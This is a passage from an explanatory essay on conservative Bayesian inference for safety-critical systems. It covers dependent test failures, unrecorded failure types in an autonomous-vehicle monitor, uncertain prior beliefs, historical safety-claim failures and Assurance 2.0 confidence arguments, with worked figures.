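(For the third row of the right-hand column, the paper gives 0.1.) In each column, the bound jumps to a uselessly high value once doubt about the tests' independence passes a threshold. The threshold is about 0.7% if the software may be fault-free and about 0.26% if that possibility is excluded. The jump occurs because 99% confidence requires the favourable belief that remains after testing to outweigh the remaining doubt by 99 to 1. Testing can reduce doubt about systems with independent failures but not about those with clustered failures, so no useful bound is possible once doubt about clustered failures alone exceeds one ninety-ninth of the favourable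 belief. Few assessors could justify having less than a quarter of one per cent doubt that their tests are independent.

Surprisingly, a few failures can improve the long-run prospects for confidence. A record that contains both failures and successes rules out λ = 1, so the remaining doubt is about systems with weaker clustering, which further testing eventually exposes. If the pfd has a lower bound, enough later successes can then bring confidence close to 100%.

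The assessor's confidence recovers this way only if her beliefs are strong at the start. Suppose the failures are isolated, and her belief in positive dependence is at least as large as her confidence in the developers' aim y. The worst-case prior can then put all her favourable belief on perfectly clustered systems, which the record has ruled out, so her confidence stays at zero permanently. If some failures were consecutive, the same happens when her belief in negative dependence is at least as large as her confidence in y.

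Salako and Zhao recommend this kind of check for any modelling assumption. The assessor replaces her model with a slightly more general one that includes the original as a special case, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. If the two models give similar answers, she has some reassurance about the assumption she relaxed, but the more general model may also be wrong. In the Klotz model, for example, each outcome depends only on the one before, and the type of dependence never changes, so the model can't represent a winter of bad driving conditions or a software update.

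### Records that omit the type of failure

A record can also mislead by leaving something out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad, considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor is a binary classifier, a program that sorts each situation into one of two classes. Here it either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Each classification counts as a demand, and the total failure probability is

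P = Pₐ + Pₘ,

where Pₐ is the probability of a false alarm and Pₘ that of a missed danger.

Logs often don't show which type of failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. To find out which, someone has to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without the braking, which is expensive and depends on a simulation. The company may therefore have only a total, such as four failures in 50,000 classifications, when a full review would have found two false alarms and two missed dangers.

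With k₁ false alarms and k₂ missed dangers in n classifications, the factor in Bayes' rule is

pₐ^k₁ × pₘ^k₂ × (1 − pₐ − pₘ)^(n − k₁ − k₂).

If the log gives only the total k, the factor is

(pₐ + pₘ)^k × (1 − pₐ − pₘ)^(n − k).

Salako and Muhammad combine these two kinds of record with two kinds of prior belief. The assessor sets either a single floor on P or a separate floor for each type of failure, and in both cases she also has a confidence bound on P. The table shows whether she can regain her earlier confidence after one failure.

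| | Type of failure not recorded | Type of failure recorded |
|---|---|---|
| One floor on the total | Yes | Never |
| A floor for each type | Yes | Yes, but it can take far longer |

If there are no failures, all four cases give the same answer. Both factors are then (1 − pₐ − pₘ)ⁿ, which depends only on the sum pₐ + pₘ, and the floors don't affect the worst case.

Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm. A single floor rules out a total failure probability of zero, but it still allows monitors that never raise false alarms and whose rare failures are all missed dangers. The worst-case prior puts all the assessor's favourable belief on such monitors. The false alarm rules them out, so her guaranteed confidence drops to zero and stays there. If the log had recorded only "one failure", those monitors would have remained possible, because the failure could have been a missed danger.

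Separate floors exclude monitors that are incapable of one type of failure, so some favourable belief survives. The next table uses the numbers from the road-testing example. The assessor is 90% confident that P is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each floor is 10⁻¹⁵. She claims the lowest bound that her clean record supports with 95% confidence, and then the monitor fails once. The table shows how many further successes she needs to make the same claim again (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

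| Successes before the failure | Type not recorded, one floor | Type recorded, separate floors |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.48 billion | 1.50 billion |
| 10 billion | 60 billion | 162 billion |
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 900 billion | 9.1 billion | 14 trillion |

For the last row, Salako and Muhammad report about 10¹³ further classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as in the cases that ignore the type. The type makes little difference for the shortest record.

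The gap grows because, when the failure's type is recorded, the worst-case prior can put the favourable belief on a monitor that was unlikely to produce the record for two reasons. With a false-alarm probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the monitor was very unlikely to raise the false alarm, and with a missed-danger probability of almost 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, it was also unlikely to get through hundreds of billions of classifications without missing a danger. Without the type, no monitor combines both reasons. A monitor with a total failure probability near the floor was unlikely to fail at all, while one with a total near 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ was unlikely to have such a long clean record but could easily have produced the one failure.

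### Throwing away detail is not caution

An assessor who counts all failures alike, ignoring their types, can be too optimistic even if she uses CBI. In the last row of the table, she would resume her claim after about nine billion successes, but she would need 14 trillion if she used the full record. Salako and Muhammad attribute this to the limits of CBI's guarantee, which holds only for the same evidence and the same statistical model. Someone with more evidence, or with a model that separates the types of failure, can reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the same prior beliefs.

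The comparison also shows the value of a more specific belief. Separate floors imply a floor on the total, so adding them can only shrink the credal set, and here they allow a finite demonstration to succeed where none could without them. The separate floors need their own evidence. Salako and Muhammad point to studies of pedestrian detection, in which even the best programs kept missing people and reporting people who weren't there. Such studies support a small floor for each type if the task, sensors and conditions are similar enough. An assessor who can't exclude very low values for one type should lower that floor, if necessary to zero, and accept that after a single failure of that type the demonstration may never succeed.

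If the types are missing and she cannot recover them, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the guaranteed confidence for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. With two failures, there could have been no false alarms, one or two. The proof expands the factor for the total:

(pₐ + pₘ)^k = Σ C(k, k₁) × pₐ^k₁ × pₘ^(k − k₁),

where C(k, k₁) is the number of ways to choose which k₁ of the k failures were false alarms. For any one prior, the confidence without types is therefore a weighted average of the confidences with types. An average cannot be lower than its smallest member, so the minimum over all combinations is a safe lower bound.

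With separate floors, this precaution can require only slightly more testing. Suppose the assessor with the beliefs above wants 95% confidence that P is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the monitor has failed twice. She needs about 2.92 billion classifications in total if she ignores the types, and about 3.07 billion if she takes the precaution (own calculation). With a single floor, taking the precaution leaves her with zero confidence.

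That zero is hard to accept, because she hasn't learned anything bad. It is another case of dilation. After one failure of unknown type, every feasible prior leaves her with some confidence. Once she learns the type, whichever it is, some feasible prior leaves her with none, but that prior is different for each type. If nobody can ever find out the type, the higher figure is a correct guarantee for the evidence she has. She needs the lower figure if her claim must still hold after somebody reviews the video.

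Neither figure allows for mistakes in the review. If the reviewers label a missed danger as a correct decision, they record a failure as a success. Salako and Muhammad leave such errors out of their model.

### Miles under different conditions

Total mileage does not show where the miles were driven. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) compares methods that treat all miles alike, including CBI, with a model that has a separate accident rate for each driving condition. The model also treats the future mix of conditions as uncertain and updates its estimate of that mix from the miles driven.

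His invented example has five conditions. The most dangerous has an expected accident rate of 0.0066 per mile and makes up an expected 10% of driving. Five cars then cover 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the most dangerous condition. The expected rate for that condition falls to 0.0047, but its expected share of future driving rises to 23%. The accident-free record therefore raises the expected overall rate from 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile (own calculation).

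The increase comes entirely from the change in the mix. If the expected shares had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.0020 (own calculation). The result therefore depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. That is reasonable for cars already in ordinary use, but not if a company deliberately sent its test cars to difficult roads.

Popov then compares the confidence each method gives after the 500 miles. The CBI assessor knows only the probability that the complete prior gives to rates at or below the target. I calculated the third column myself.

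| Target, in accidents per mile | CBI as published | CBI recalculated | Complete prior, all miles alike | Complete prior, separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.002 | 53.6% | 41.2% | 56.0% | 36.1% |
| 0.003 | 92.6% | 82.1% | 91.2% | 76.3% |

The published CBI figure in the last row cannot be right, because it is higher than the result from a complete prior that agrees with the same belief and uses the same model. For the two higher targets, the published calculation puts all the favourable belief at a rate of 0.001, although the stated belief allows it to lie at the target. Placing it there gives the lower figures in the third column. These are still higher than the figures from the model with separate conditions, so Popov's main point still holds that CBI with a single accident rate is not always conservative compared with a more detailed model.

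He also objects that CBI can be far too pessimistic. If two of the 500 miles had involved accidents, guaranteed confidence in the target of 0.001 would drop to about one in 750,000, compared with 2.2% in the detailed model. The CBI figure depends on his floor of 10⁻⁵, where the worst-case prior puts the favourable belief. The complete prior gives almost no probability to rates below 10⁻⁴, and the CBI assessor could have used this as a further belief.

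Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI would have been conservative in this comparison if it had used a model with the same driving conditions. The assessor would then have to record miles and accidents separately for each condition, and state the beliefs she can defend about the accident rate in each condition and the future mix of conditions. Popov's own model also requires assumptions about accident rates. It treats the rates in different conditions as independent, so a clean record on motorways does not change the estimated accident rate on city streets, even if one fault could cause crashes on both. He calls this a strong assumption that needs validation.

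## What a stronger assumption costs if it is wrong

Adding a belief can only improve an assessor's guaranteed result or leave it unchanged, but she must also defend that belief. If it is unsound, she takes the worst case over the wrong set of priors, and the result may be more favourable than her evidence allows. Suppose she gives fault-freeness a probability of 90% when her evidence supports only 50%. After a failure-free record of any length, she will calculate a worst-case risk of 2.6% that a failure occurs over an equally long future period. If she had used 50%, the risk would be 17.2%.

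### Strength and credibility

Economists face the same trade-off when they predict the effects of policies. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes partial identification, the study of what data can establish under assumptions weak enough to believe. The answer is usually a range. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained", which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

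His simplest example is missing data, and it also applies to test records. Suppose an operator can read the logs for 95% of a system's demands, and the system failed on 0.1% of those. If she assumes nothing about the lost logs, the overall failure rate is between 0.095% and 5.095%. If she assumes that logs went missing at random, it is 0.1% (own calculation). The second answer is more precise, but too low if failures tend to destroy the logs. The upper end of the range is x + y − xy, the formula for a single confidence bound before testing, with the share of lost logs in place of the doubt.

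For partial prior beliefs, part of Manski's law follows from logic. A set of beliefs is sound only if every belief in it is sound, so adding a belief can't make the set more likely to be sound. If three beliefs each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that at least one is unsound could be as high as 15%.

Researchers in Manski's field usually start with weak assumptions and then show what each stronger one adds. A safety assessor can do the same. In the earlier comparison, a regulator who rejects the belief in fault-freeness can use the second confidence bound instead. The worst-case expected pfd after 10,000 successes then rises from 0.000027 to 0.000077. Manski argues that weak assumptions give people who disagree about the stronger ones some common ground.

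The top-level claim of a safety case involves a similar choice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk with the claim that harm above a stated size has no more than a stated probability. The first claim is stronger, but confidence in the argument for it may be lower.

### Why testing may not expose the error

The 2011 tables of Bishop and colleagues suggest that a long test would do little to correct a bad starting belief. With α = 0.9 and 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005, their probability of fault-freeness rises only from 0.9 to 0.937 after 1,000 failure-free demands. That rise is overstated, for the reason given earlier, and the guaranteed figure is 0.904 (own calculation). Yet the same belief, which the test has hardly checked, makes the worst-case expected pfd about 16 times lower than it would be without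 α.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

[Pr(e | c) − Pr(e | not c)] ÷ [Pr(e | c) + Pr(e | not c)].

The measure is 1 for evidence that could not have occurred if the claim were false, and 0 for evidence that was equally likely whether the claim was true or false. For example, the claim might be that a system has no faults, and the evidence might be 1,000 successes. A fault-free system is certain to produce them. A faulty system with a pfd of 0.0005 would produce them with probability 0.61, which gives a measure of 0.24. If the faulty system's pfd were 10⁻⁵ instead, the measure would be only 0.005 (own calculation).

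The record provides even less evidence about whether 90% was the right prior probability. Suppose one assessor is 90% confident that the system is fault-free and another is 50% confident, and both think a faulty system would have a pfd of 0.0005. The probability of a clean record over 1,000 demands is then 96% under the first assessor's prior and 80% under the second's (own calculation), so a clean record is only 1.2 times as likely under the first.

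A failure would prove that this system has a fault, but it would not show that an assessor was wrong to be 90% confident that it had none, because sound judgments at that level are wrong about one time in ten. Finding out whether such figures are too high requires comparing them with what happened to many systems.

### Discounting a doubtful belief

An assessor who doubts the argument behind a belief can include that doubt in her calculation. Suppose the argument supports α = 0.9 if it is right, but has a 10% chance of being worthless. In that event she has no grounds for believing in fault-freeness, so she counts nothing for it:

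α = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

She then uses 0.81 wherever she would have used 0.9. From the earlier formula for survival, the worst-case risk of a failure within a period as long as the one already survived is

(1 − √α) ÷ (1 + √α).

The discount raises this risk from 2.6% to 5.3%. It nearly doubles the doubt 1 − α, from 10% to 19%, and the risk is about a quarter of that doubt when α is close to 1. The table shows the effect of other discounts (own calculation).

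| Chance that the argument for α = 0.9 is worthless | Discounted α | Risk of failure over as long again | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence that P ≤ 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 2.6% | 7,500 |
| 1% | 0.891 | 2.9% | 8,400 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 5.3% | 14,900 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 11.5% | 24,100 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 19.7% | 31,400 |

In the last row she needs more demands than the 30,000 of the classical method.

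Assigning zero probability of fault-freeness when the argument fails is cautious. If other evidence would still support a 50% probability of fault-freeness, the discounted α is 0.86 and the risk is 3.8% (own calculation). This evidence must be independent of whatever made the argument fail.

Doubt about the supporting argument weakens high-confidence beliefs the most. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that P is at most 0.0005, but there is a 10% chance that her argument is worthless. Allowing for that chance lowers her confidence to 89.1% and makes the odds that the bound is false 12 times as high. After 50 successes, her worst-case expected pfd is about 0.0014 instead of 0.00057 (own calculation). Her confidence in the bound cannot exceed her confidence in the argument unless something else supports the bound when the argument fails.

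Even considerable doubt about other beliefs can have little effect on the result. In the road-testing example with one fatality, moving 10% of the belief below the floor increased the required mileage by less than 1%. An assessor can therefore calculate which of her beliefs matter most and focus on defending those.

If she is also unsure about the 10% discount and takes off another tenth, α falls to 0.73, and there is no mathematical rule for when to stop discounting. She eventually needs a figure from outside her own argument, such as how often similar arguments have turned out to be wrong.

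### Safety claims that proved wrong

Some safety assessments have been badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, and the Fukushima nuclear power station, where reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. Both had been through costly assessments before they were allowed to operate. Near misses or new analyses reveal less dramatic errors.

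The bound on the risk from a new system works like the earlier one for a single confidence bound, except that it assumes a failure probability equal to a stated upper limit, instead of 1, if the claim is wrong. If an assessor is 99% confident in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and certain that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻³, the expected failure probability could still be as high as about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure.

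Strigini returned to the subject in a June 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, at a workshop of IFIP WG10.4, a working group on dependable computing. He described expensive safety analyses as "so often wrong" and stressed that he was not accusing anyone of dishonesty. He asked the audience to imagine that 90% of new, properly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one on one flight in a hundred. A passenger who knows only that a model is newly certified then faces a risk of an accident of up to about one in a thousand.

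These percentages are illustrative. The 737 MAX and Fukushima cannot show how often safety claims are wrong, because people remember them for having failed. Bishop and colleagues therefore want companies and regulators to study how often such claims have been wrong, and by how much. In their conference slides, they ask for this history for each kind of system and each kind of claim.

At the time of the 2025 talk, Strigini and his co-workers were planning a report on airworthiness directives, the orders that aviation regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service. These records could be more representative than famous disasters, but they would still need interpretation, because a flaw that engineers found and fixed may have added too little risk to make the original claim false.

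Strigini also recommends backup claims. An engineer might claim a probability of 10⁻⁷ and add that, even if this is wrong, other facts support 10⁻⁴. The second claim would be unnecessary if the first were certain, but regulators like to see such material, and he thinks they are right. If the engineer is 90% confident in 10⁻⁷ and has no backup claim, her worst-case risk on the first flight is about 10%. If she is also 99% confident that the risk is at most 10⁻⁴, the worst case falls to about 1%, and if she is certain of that limit, it falls to 10⁻⁵ (own calculation).

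Like the cap on P discussed earlier, a limit of 10⁻⁴ held with certainty stops helping once the record is long enough, here after about 10,000 flights without an accident (own calculation). A backup claim also has to rest on different facts from the main claim, or the same mistake could invalidate both.

Official risk figures rarely include doubt, which is odd if it matters this much. Bishop and colleagues give several explanations in their slides. Treating a verified claim as true is simpler, and companies and politicians are under pressure not to appear to gamble with lives. People who accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents are often uneasy about being unsure of that probability. Bishop and colleagues accept that treating verified claims as true might have some social benefits, such as preventing certain kinds of corruption, but they think it encourages other kinds.

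### Where the stated probabilities come from

A requirement is not evidence for a prior belief that a system meets it. Strigini recalls that in the 1980s Bev Littlewood heard Airbus promote its computerised flight controls with a figure of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight, and asked how the company had turned that requirement into a fact. Bishop and colleagues noted in 2011 that the standard IEC 61508 sets failure-probability levels for safety functions without any guidance on how confident people can be that a system meets them.

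*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* distinguishes the bound y from the assessor's confidence in it. The bound comes from the engineering requirements. The assessor judges how confident she is in it after looking at independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. Two careful assessors can reach different levels of confidence from the same evidence.

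Structured expert elicitation turns such judgments into probabilities. An interviewer might describe several possible outcomes, such as a failure in the first year, and ask the expert how surprising each would be. The interviewer follows a set protocol and records the reasons for each answer, which makes the judgment easier to check and less prone to known biases. The American nuclear risk studies published as NUREG-1150 used formal elicitation for quantities with too few measurements. The protocol cannot uncover a true prior probability, because none exists. If the experts' answers still allow a wide range of values, the paper recommends repeating the calculation with different ones.

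A track record depends less on opinion, but it must be long to support a strong belief. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the products of its process are free of dangerous faults. The classical method requires 29 fault-free products in a row, or 299 to show the same for 99% of products. An assessor who used a uniform prior for the fault-free share could give the next product a 90% chance of being fault-free after only eight fault-free products (own calculation). But the assessor would have to justify that prior too, and their beliefs about the fault-free share may also be incomplete.

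The result also depends on which systems count as similar. In an invented example, a regulator has records of 40 protection systems, four of which had dangerous faults. This suggests α = 0.9 for the next one. But the new system uses a certain type of sensor, and two of the eight earlier systems with that sensor were faulty. This smaller group suggests α = 0.75, which raises the risk of a failure over another period of the same length from 2.6% to 7.2%. The higher fault rate could easily be due to chance. If the sensor had no effect, there would still be a 17% probability that at least two of the four faulty systems had it (own calculation).

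A narrow comparison class is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and people can disagree in good faith about the right balance. They can also choose a class because it gives the answer they want. CBI makes this easy because they can work backwards from a requirement. For example, an α of 0.961 is just enough to reduce the risk over an equally long future to 1% (own calculation). Manski lists choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion among the practices that produce unjustified certainty. A regulator can guard against this practice by having people record the comparison class and their beliefs before anyone calculates the result.

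### How much to assume

Some analysts would still prefer to use a complete prior and check how much the conclusion changes with the prior's shape. A complete prior can use everything an expert knows, including vague knowledge that is hard to express as a bound. It also answers every question from one consistent set of beliefs, whereas Salako and Muhammad leave answering several questions at once with CBI to future work. But the checks cover only the shapes that somebody thought to try.

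A cautious regulator might instead accept only weak beliefs that hardly anyone would dispute. The resulting bounds are credible but may be too wide to use. Manski recounts that in 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested very cautious calculations for surveys with missing answers, and that Cochran later played the idea down because the possible errors were too large for the results to be useful. Manski thinks researchers who get such wide bounds should accept that their evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

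Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that CBI can support claims of extremely low failure probabilities only with prior beliefs that strongly influence the result. A regulator who rejects such beliefs in effect refuses to approve any system based on such a claim until it has a long service record. That may be right for a reactor, but people may be harmed while they wait for a medical device or a safer car.

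Salako and Muhammad suggest a compromise for future work, which is to replace exact probabilities with ranges. An expert who hesitates over 90% may be comfortable with "between 80% and 95%". If this range is for α and the record is clean, the worst-case risk over an equally long future runs from 5.6% at 80% to 1.3% at 95% (own calculation). CBI would use the worst case, 5.6%, so the expert could have said "at least 80%" and got the same result. The upper end of the range matters when a higher probability in one interval could make the answer worse.

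A range is most useful after a failure, when the guarantee depends on a minimum probability for the middle interval. The lower end of the range provides that minimum, but the assessor still has to choose and defend exact numbers for both ends.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the reasons for a belief. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, builds on the assurance case, an argument arranged as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. They want each step to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. An argument that a system is safe because it handles every hazard on a list therefore also needs evidence that the list is complete. Anyone writing a case who cannot make a step deductive has to mark the gap and justify it.

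They then search for defeaters, reasons the argument might fail. Some defeaters are evidence against a claim, while others show that the evidence for it is too weak. For example, if engineers checked a test oracle thoroughly on the previous version of a system and the requirements have since changed, those checks don't show whether the oracle can correctly judge the system against the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building a case for the opposite of the main claim, because people who build a safety case tend to interpret all the evidence as supporting it. They consider a belief justified when the assessors have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but the assessors have to know about them and accept them deliberately.

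An assurance case can supply the prior belief that CBI needs. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults. They say that after n hours without a failure, CBI allows her to expect another 10n hours without one. The probability of that is at least 96.4%. If there is a 10% chance that the argument behind her 95% is worthless, the worst-case risk of a failure in those 10n hours rises from 3.6% to 10.7% (own calculation).

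Turning a good argument into a figure such as 95% is the hard part. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) do not generally recommend putting numbers on the weight of evidence, and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, and they consider the support for the claim, the case against it and the residual doubts separately. CBI, however, needs a number, so it cannot start from a rating such as "high".

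Counting resolved defeaters doesn't give a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to write the result as 9|10 when assessors have resolved nine out of ten defeaters. This doesn't mean 90%, because the remaining defeater may invalidate the argument and the count leaves out any that nobody thought of.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calculates probabilities from the structure of the argument, with different rules depending on how independent the supporting claims are. Such a calculation can be demanding. If a main claim needs five supporting claims and the assessor is 98% confident in each, her doubts could add up to 10%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the main claim, she would need 99% confidence in each of the five (own calculation).

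### Priors that nobody holds

Critics of CBI can object that its conclusions rest on beliefs that no sensible person has. For example, after 1,000 successes and with α = 0.9, the worst-case prior for surviving another 1,000 demands allows only two possibilities: the system has no faults, or its pfd is exactly 0.00072 (own calculation). Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the statements she made, and that the worst-case prior is only a cautious interpretation of the evidence that is consistent with those statements. If she had held that prior before the test, her remaining doubt would have been justified, and nothing she has stated shows that she would have been wrong to hold it.

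The objection is harder to answer when the assessor reports results repeatedly. The worst-case prior depends on the record, so she could not have chosen it in advance, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* acknowledges. After 1,000 successes, a sceptic who started with the prior above would put the risk over the next 1,000 demands at 2.6%. After 10,000 successes, the same sceptic would put the risk over the next 10,000 at only 0.008%. CBI still gives 2.6%, because the worst-case prior for the longer record puts the faulty system's pfd ten times lower (own calculation). Each CBI figure is a correct worst case for its own record, but no one starting from a single prior would reach both. This is why, in the earlier roll-out example, the limits for the separate stages added up to more than the risk of the whole programme.

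An expert who finds a worst-case prior absurd usually has a reason, such as knowing that faults in this kind of software tend to show up early or that a second device would catch the failures the prior implies. She can add that reason to her stated beliefs if her evidence supports it. If she can't give a reason that would persuade a regulator, the regulator has no grounds for ruling out the prior.
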